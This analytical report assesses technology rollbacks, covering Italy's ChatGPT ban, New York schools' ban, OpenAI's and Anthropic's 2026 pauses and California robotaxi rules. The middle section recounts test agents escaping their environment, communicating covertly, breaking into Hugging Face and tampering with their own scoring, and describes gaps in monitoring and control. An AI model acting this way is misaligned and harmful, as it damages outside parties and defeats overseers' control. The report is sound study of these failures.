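The 50% figure refers to *releases*, finished versions of software that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the ban reduced the chance of publishing a release on a given day by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

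Only about 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points over two days means about 23 fewer occasions when one of them published a release. The published margin of error allows for a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. This is some evidence that the ban briefly disrupted programmers' work, but it doesn't show that the ban halved it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were evading the ban. The easiest way was a *virtual private network* (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. They compared Italian behaviour with a prediction based on trends in other EU countries. Google's index of VPN searches, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points higher than predicted on the first Monday of the ban and averaged 21 points higher over the week.

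Because people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but about 9% more used *bridges*, unlisted entry points that are harder to block. They concluded that developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban and then returned to normal. The timing is consistent with this, but the data do not show whether the people who published fewer releases also searched for VPNs.

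### How the later studies changed the result

A larger study by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced the first one and found no overall fall in output. It covered 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and examined four working days on each side of the ban. It also used a broader measure of output, which included adding code and closing *issues* (reported bugs or tasks).

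| Chance per user per day | All users | Accounts from 2017 or later | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output, average | 23.1% | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Change due to the ban | +0.6 points | +1.9 points | −0.8 points |
| Closing an issue, average | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Change due to the ban | −0.5 points | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

Newer users seemed to produce more without ChatGPT. Their output rose by 1.9 points, which is only weakly significant, but a similar measure of output showed a clearer rise of 2.2 points. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users' overall output did not change significantly, although they closed somewhat fewer issues.

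Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that early ChatGPT gave beginners code with errors they could not easily recognise. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Either way, the finding concerns a 2023 chatbot, and today's coding agents are far more capable.

The split by experience is crude because it uses the age of the account. Somebody who had used GitHub for six years could count as inexperienced, as could a veteran programmer with a new account. The overall result also depends on allowing Italy and the comparison countries to have different underlying trends, as the main analysis does. Without that adjustment, the ban appears to have significantly increased output among all users. In a separate analysis of official packages for the programming language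 Python, experienced contributors produced less.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced its measure of productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews and discussions of other people's work increased by 9.6%. Less experienced developers had the largest productivity losses, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

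Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to study software development, which takes repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to prefer their estimate for the whole ban. But a longer study also gives unrelated events more time to affect the result. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. One day is 5% of the working days in a four-week ban, so the holiday could matter for an estimate of this size.

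If the 6.4% figure is right, each developer lost the equivalent of a little more than one day's work because of the ban. The ban may have hurt other professions too. According to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the forecasts became less accurate.

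These losses are large enough that the Garante should have tried deadlines first, unless it had good reason to think OpenAI would ignore them. But nobody has put a comparable value on the privacy protections the ban helped secure, so the losses don't show that it was an overcorrection.

### New York City's schools

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, banned ChatGPT in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released it. According to *New York City's Public Schools Reverse Their Ban on ChatGPT* (Price, 2023), the city's education department was worried about "negative impacts on student learning" and about whether the content was safe and accurate. The district was also concerned about cheating, and it put ChatGPT on a list of restricted websites with Netflix, Roblox and YouTube (Education Week, 2023). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked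 it.

The New York ban covered only school networks and devices (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban*, 2023). Students could still use ChatGPT on their phones or at home, where they do much of the writing that teachers feared a chatbot would do for them. The ban probably most affected students who depended on school computers. They couldn't use those computers to cheat with ChatGPT or to learn how to use it.

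The district's head, David Banks, ended the ban on 18 May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard. Now, we're determined to embrace its potential*, he described the district's approach as evolving after a cautious start. He blamed "knee-jerk fear" for the failure to see what AI could offer students and teachers, and argued that students would need to understand AI in their working lives. The district would now encourage schools to explore AI, give staff teaching materials and collect what schools learned. Klein (2023) reports in *180 Degree Turn* that the district announced an Artificial Intelligence Policy Lab in October to guide its approach.

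Banks's change of mind does not show that the ban was an overcorrection. He gave no figures for cheating, learning or use of ChatGPT before and after. A short pause while teachers changed their assignments could have been sensible. The ban was also so easy to avoid that it probably did little good or harm. The district would have learned more from a trial in some schools than from imposing a citywide ban and then reversing it.

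### Why did access return so quickly?

Repair best explains GPT-4o's return, because OpenAI already had a working substitute. It also helps explain Gemini's slower return, since Google waited for a new image model and more testing. In Italy, OpenAI met enough of the regulator's demands to resume service, but the regulator, the Garante, later argued that serious violations remained. New York's schools unblocked ChatGPT without waiting for a repair. It could still write a student's essay in May, but the district had decided this was no longer reason enough to block it.

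Evasion weakened the bans in Italy and New York, but there is little evidence that it ended them. Italian searches for VPNs rose most on the first Monday and were roughly normal again by the end of that week, three weeks before the ban ended. Banks said New York dropped its ban because AI was valuable to students, although a ban that students could avoid with their phones was presumably easier to give up. Evasion did not restore the features that Microsoft and Google had restricted, because the limits applied inside the products. Dissatisfied users could complain or switch to a competitor.

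Complaints influenced Microsoft. When it first raised Bing's limits, it said that many users had asked for longer chats. It also had a commercial reason to raise the limit of five questions per conversation quickly, because it was trying to win users from Google. About 90 days after the launch, Microsoft reported more than half a billion chats, over 100 million daily Bing users and a growing share of the search market.

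Competition is a weaker explanation for Gemini, because Google had strong rivals in 2024 but kept images of people switched off for six months. That may be because the feature was a small part of Gemini, whereas long conversations were central to Bing's new chatbot. More embarrassing pictures may also have hurt Google more than the delay did. Internal records of what each company expected to lose could distinguish between these explanations, but neither company has published them.

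## How did OpenAI and Anthropic respond when their agents attacked outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skill when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

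The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so the rollbacks mostly affected the companies' own research. Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, had reached the public through finished products.

### OpenAI's missed chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

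| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
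| 7 July | Repairs were in place | Hacking evaluations restarted |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and halted many other runs |
| 25 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

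Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI under-reacted, even without hindsight, by letting the evaluation run continue after the alert on 27 June. The alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff traced it to the right evaluation. They already knew that the agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, and an unforeseen failure is a reason to pause until somebody finds the cause. Stopping the run would have delayed one test. If that delay cost $100,000 and a break-in would cost everyone affected $10 million in total, stopping would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point.

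OpenAI has more or less conceded that it should have responded sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have.

The restart on 7 July is easier to defend. Staff had found a security fault, repaired it and told the software's maker. But the repair did not address why the agents had been looking for such faults, and by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which another team had seen in May and on-call staff had found in June. The restart was reasonable given what those leaders knew, but not given what OpenAI's staff collectively knew. Legal advice about Robodebt had similarly gone unused because the wrong department held it.

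### What OpenAI halted and how work resumed

After the discovery, OpenAI halted research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. They then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

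OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This late stage of training, which rewards high-scoring behaviour, was a plausible cause of the break-in. OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the model mainly responsible and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased as training went on.

By mid-August, OpenAI had set stricter conditions for research:

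- Code that a model writes must run in stronger isolation from other systems.
- Network controls must hold even if an agent takes over one workload or service.
- OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.
- Work on hacking, or on an upcoming model called Astra, must meet the strictest security level.

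Engineers can check most of these conditions. OpenAI's condition for lifting the hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run is much vaguer. It wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI's update that day gave no restart date.

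### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it.

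On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they did not think that stopping it was necessary. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own account, people still had to order it. Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases was a longer-term goal.

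OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers.

OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so detecting this incident is an easy test. An earlier warning would also have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue.

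In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, highlighted a case that shows why the human response matters. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. But another two and a half hours passed before anyone killed the run, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot. The delay did not necessarily breach the 30-minute rule, which covers only the most serious alerts.

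### The release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had therefore set the trigger for the Astra slowdown in advance, whereas it improvised the July halt.

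OpenAI had already made a smaller safety pause before the one in August, which Fortune describes as the company's first in response to safety concerns. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed, and then built new tests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI brought the model back for limited internal use under deliberately strict controls, which it later adjusted to cause fewer needless interruptions.

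OpenAI began releasing Astra in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), 27 days after the slowdown. OpenAI had not found Astra less dangerous than it feared. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, and that it resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reports that the released version was limited to defensive uses, with more advanced functions becoming available in stages through a programme for defenders.

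Those safeguards make it harder for customers to misuse Astra. The new monitoring and isolation more directly address the fault in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

OpenAI slowed down again within weeks. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that the company had pulled back its next model, GPT-6.1.

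### How much research did the restrictions stop?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that training runs used. In the week after the Astra restrictions of 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

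If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, their use fell by about 59 and other models' use rose by about 50. That rise was 17.2%, so the other models must have been using about 290 units before it. Total use therefore fell from about 390 units to just over 380, or roughly 2%.

So the Astra restrictions moved research to other models and hardly reduced it. That made them less of a burden on OpenAI but may also have made them less protective, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not an Astra model, had taken part in the break-in. The other models were running under stricter controls than in July, though. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays" but has not quantified either.

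### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's three incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, which had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests.

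Nolan describes Anthropic's response as a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the pause was narrower:

| What Anthropic paused | Situation on 31 August |
|---|---|
| Outside partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Running again under new rules for partners |
| Its own hacking evaluations | Running again after a brief pause, with new monitoring and stronger isolation |
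| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Mostly running after several weeks, with some waiting for manual review or better monitoring |

An *environment* here is a set of tasks with their tools and scoring. Anthropic gave two reasons for the pauses. First, it had relied largely on the setup of the test environment for protection, when it needed several layers. Second, its models would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and may have reasoned their way into treating real systems as part of a simulation.

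Anthropic's new monitoring can act faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) detects a model trying to escape its test environment, the system blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending one test task by mistake does little harm, so Anthropic can tolerate quite a few false alarms.

People can still undermine this kind of system. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake on 27 June.

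### Anthropic's earlier freeze

Anthropic had made a larger change to its training before any of these incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as impossible tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and allowed each one back only after someone had fixed it.

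The freeze did not prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic admits that its spring security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. As with Washington's subway, much of the fault lay in areas the freeze did not cover.

But the freeze may have prevented something worse. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that had been vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that flawed training can cause such behaviour, and it supports pausing the riskier environments. However, Anthropic concentrated the flaws on purpose and another AI model simulated the systems under attack, so the experiment does not show how much the freeze reduced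 the danger in practice.

### What METR's reviews covered

METR has published two reviews of OpenAI's conduct with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. For the first, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In a summary of that review with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI had defined the relevant period as 7–13 July.

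That period begins after OpenAI's most questionable decisions, so it leaves out the warning in May, the choice to continue on 27 June and the response to the outage on 5 July. The review is good evidence about the agents, but not about how well OpenAI's managers responded to early signs of trouble.

The second review, published in October, concerned monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two researchers had access to OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this.

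The October findings strengthen the case that OpenAI under-reacted before the break-in, because its monitoring had more gaps than the incident revealed. But neither review tested the safeguards OpenAI introduced in August, so they cannot show whether the pause lasted long enough. METR has said that a fuller investigation would involve looking for the root causes in training and checking whether the planned fixes would remove them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

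A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets after a transport accident, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

### Were the pauses excessive or self-serving?

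Some security experts thought that the alarm about the incident was exaggerated. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged colleagues to put it in perspective. He runs research at a security company and wrote two days after OpenAI's disclosure, before either company had announced a pause in training, so his argument is not a criticism of the pauses. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident meant. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

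Judged by the losses they caused, there is little reason to think the pauses went too far. Customers could still use existing products, so the main loss was a delay to new models. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work into its new secure environments, which limited the loss of information. An unforeseen failure had just harmed an outside company, and other models might have had the same fault, so a two-week delay to find out more was reasonable. A long hold on the largest run would be harder to justify without a stated condition for ending it.

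The companies also had selfish reasons to look careful. Nolan notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had lasted several weeks and was mostly over. It had therefore probably begun before Anthropic made the claim.

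But Anthropic's silence also suggests that it did not pause for publicity, because a company seeking credit would have announced the pause immediately. OpenAI likewise halted its runs before telling the public about its role in the break-in. Both companies had good safety reasons to pause, and wanting to appear responsible probably influenced their public statements more than their actions.

### Were the pauses too little?

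Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His criticism of ad hoc decisions fits the July halt better than the Astra slowdown, which followed a written policy. But it applies to both restarts, because OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

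Others doubted that the companies had dealt with the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, acknowledged that OpenAI's halt was significant, but guessed that the underlying problem was a growing reliance on reinforcement learning to train smarter models for longer tasks. If so, better isolation would contain the misbehaviour but not stop new models from learning it. OpenAI has also changed its training to discourage such behaviour, but it is too early to know how well this works.

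In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus objected that companies were handling a growing number of AI problems through "afterthought, rather than forethought". His complaint fits the charge of under-reaction before the break-in, but it does not show that the later pause was too short.

Recalling the agents that customers already use would have been a much broader response, and OpenAI's evidence suggests it would have gone too far. In preliminary tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions have. Even at that lower rate, there would be ten times as many attacks if customers ran 1,000 times as many tasks of the same kind. But few customers set agents extremely hard hacking tasks with the safeguards switched off, so restricting hacking work would remove much of the risk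 while leaving most other uses alone.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The company did not ask for a recall either.

Pauses at two companies also do little about the risk from others. By early October, as Rein notes, Google's Gemini had reportedly hacked three companies. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious incident in a given month, the chance of at least one incident is 27%. If one developer pauses, that chance falls only to 19%, and that developer may lose customers to the others.

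To deal with this, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

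OpenAI's first halt began before the public knew that its agents were responsible, so the letter cannot explain it, although some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a result of the letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit for the letter to two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, which Adler co-founded, and calls the rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it a conspiracy theory. Both companies could still benefit from a rule that made their competitors slow down too. That is a reason to examine the details of any such rule, but it does not weaken the argument that a pause at one company leaves most of the risk in place.

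## What changed when robotaxi regulators could restrict instead of suspend?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause and when to restart. A robotaxi company in California has less freedom, because its cars need permits from the state's DMV. Until April 2026, the DMV's rules only let it suspend or revoke a failing fleet's permit, unless the company agreed to something milder.

Before the rules changed, the DMV had used these powers against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

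Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Rounding errors had caused the driving software to shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The company corrected the code immediately, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, accepted the repair for all three affected cars. By late 2022 the DMV was letting Pony.ai drive again, but only with a trained safety driver who could take over.

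Under the old rules, California issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public, so the DMV could take away one permit and leave another in place. But a company left with only the safety-driver permit could not run a driverless car on any street at any hour.

### Cruise's fleet cut and the October crash

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, won approval for paid rides around the clock in August 2023. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. California's DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, instead of suspending its permit.

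Halving a fleet roughly halves the miles it drives and therefore the expected number of failures, but it does not change how often each car fails. Keeping Cruise out of the busiest districts or off the road at certain hours might have dealt with the problem better, but the DMV had no power to order either.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull out of traffic, as its software was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her 20 feet.

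The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing on 24 October, but let the company keep testing with safety drivers. Two days later Cruise halted driverless cars in its other cities too. It never regained the California permits. GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, and it now uses the technology in driver assistance for private cars. (The California State Assembly's paper calls the suspension a revocation in one place and dates GM's decision to October.)

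### The crash or the concealment?

The DMV gave two main reasons for the suspension: the cars were not safe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had shown them a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had meant to play the full video without explaining it, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

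Unsafe performance and misrepresentation were each sufficient legal grounds for immediate suspension. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a late draft of the new rules that also shows the old wording, lists them separately.

The timing also doesn't show whether the DMV was reacting to the crash or to the omission, because it discovered the omission and the worst part of the crash at about the same time. By its own account, it first learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full video on 13 October. The 22 days it waited after the crash are therefore weak evidence that the crash alone had not alarmed it.

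The DMV suspended Pony.ai for a crash alone, and that crash was far less serious than Cruise's. Cruise's failure was also new, and the rest of its fleet could probably fail the same way, which justified a pause regardless of what the company had disclosed. So the crash was probably enough for the DMV to suspend Cruise.

Cruise's concealment may explain more of the suspension's length. Cruise had a repair within weeks, when it recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision, but 13 months later it still had no driverless permit in California. The repair could not resolve the DMV's doubts about Cruise's honesty, a kind of distrust that Lee and See trace to *purpose*.

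Cruise also lost its chief executive and a quarter of its staff that winter, so it might have returned slowly even without the suspension. GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand the business, and to growing competition. The suspension probably made both problems worse, but GM might have made the same decision anyway.

### The rules of April 2026

The new rules took effect in stages from 28 April 2026 and let the California DMV give milder orders.

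| | Rules from 2018 | Rules from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the DMV can give | Suspend or revoke a permit | Also restrict fleet, area, road type, weather or hours, or require a person in the car |
| Test miles for an ordinary car | No set number | 50,000 with a safety driver, then 50,000 without |
| Crash reports from cars serving the public | Not required by the DMV | Required |
| Reports of miles driven and stalled cars, once serving the public | Not required | Required |

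Heavy trucks, which the old rules excluded, need ten times the test mileage at each stage.

A company also needs the DMV's approval before it adds a new type of road, a new area or a new vehicle model, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Under the draft, ordinary cars would have to complete another 25,000 test miles before such a change.

Restrictions normally require 30 days' notice, but the DMV can impose one immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can then submit data showing how it has corrected the fault. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the data. The rule sets no numerical threshold for the data and no deadline for the DMV's decision.

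The draft would let a company challenge an immediate restriction within five days and get a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction would stay in force in the meantime. This would limit how long the DMV can act without explaining itself, though the DMV would not have to say in advance what evidence would be good enough.

The California State Assembly's paper describes the new powers as mirroring the voluntary cut that Cruise accepted in 2023. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the reform does not change the requirements for passenger services set by the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other robotaxi regulator.

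### Waymo's repeated trips into roadworks

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. The dates up to 29 June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the manufacturer supplied and NHTSA published.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events, cars pass closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it makes changes |
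| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations with new software |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the new software |
| Late July | Public freeway rides start to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
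| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |

The Phoenix cars had missed signs at planned closures, and Waymo responded with changes that included better awareness of closures. In the Bay Area, the cars' software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Li and Zhao warn against drawing too broad a lesson from an incident, but Waymo's lesson in April seems to have been too narrow.

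The June repair was more ambitious. It improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also let remote staff help more.

It is unclear whether any regulator ordered the May stop. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted" freeway operations, and the recall report attributes the decision to the company's safety committee. But *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) quotes a November DMV statement that refers to "a prior restriction" after the May incidents. That phrase could mean a DMV order or Waymo's own decision.

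In August, between the recall and the ban, the state gave Waymo more freedom elsewhere. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. The DMV had already approved both the area and the vehicle.

The November order came six days after the incident on US 101. It covers driverless testing as well as rides, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's own pause outside California covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway rides had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

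The public learned of the order only on 17 November. Until then, a passenger could have noticed that the app no longer offered freeway routes, but would not have known that the DMV considered those routes dangerous.

### Did the June repair work?

The recurrence in November shows that the repair was incomplete. It doesn't show that the repair was useless.

Together, the recall report and the DMV describe cars entering closures on four dates. Dates are a better count than cars because cars that entered a closure on the same day may have encountered the same cones. Three of the dates fell in the roughly six months that Waymo offered public freeway rides before the May stop. The fourth fell in the just over three months that it offered them after the late July return. Even if the repair had changed nothing, there would have been about a 50% chance of one or no such dates in the later period.

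The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the repair worked. A proper comparison would divide all incursions, including the "other events" that the recall report mentions but doesn't describe, by the freeway miles driven in each period. The return was gradual, so few miles may have been driven in the later period, which would make even one incident a worse result.

### Eighty-two percent fewer crashes and an "imminent hazard"

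*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The DMV's finding is consistent with this because it concerns one situation on one kind of road, whereas the company's figures average over everything its cars do. Those figures also end in June, before most of the driving with the new software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make old miles hard to interpret.

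Did the ban make freeways safer? An example with invented rates shows what the answer depends on:

- Human drivers cause one injury crash per million freeway miles, and Waymo's 82% advantage holds on freeways.
- Every banned ride becomes a human-driven one, so the ban adds 0.82 injury crashes per million miles.
- Waymo's cars enter construction zones 1.6 times per million freeway miles.

The ban would reduce injury crashes only if about half of those incursions injured somebody. That seems unlikely, since Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the November encounters on US 101.

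But most injury crashes are minor, and a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed may well kill them. If one such collision counted as much as 50 ordinary injury crashes, the ban would prevent as much harm as it caused if about one incursion in 100 hit a worker. Sixteen incursions are too few to show whether the risk is that high, even if none of them hurt anyone. If each had a 1% chance of hitting a worker, there would still be an 85% chance that none of the 16 did.

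The calculation overstates the harm from the ban, because some riders will take a slower Waymo on city streets. It also leaves out the highway patrol incident. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV could have imposed a milder restriction, barring freeway driving only at night, when road crews do much of their work, or only near scheduled closures. Neither option would have addressed attempts to overtake the police, and Waymo had already tried to avoid planned closures. Requiring a trained person in the car would have been similar to the actual order, which still allows supervised freeway tests.

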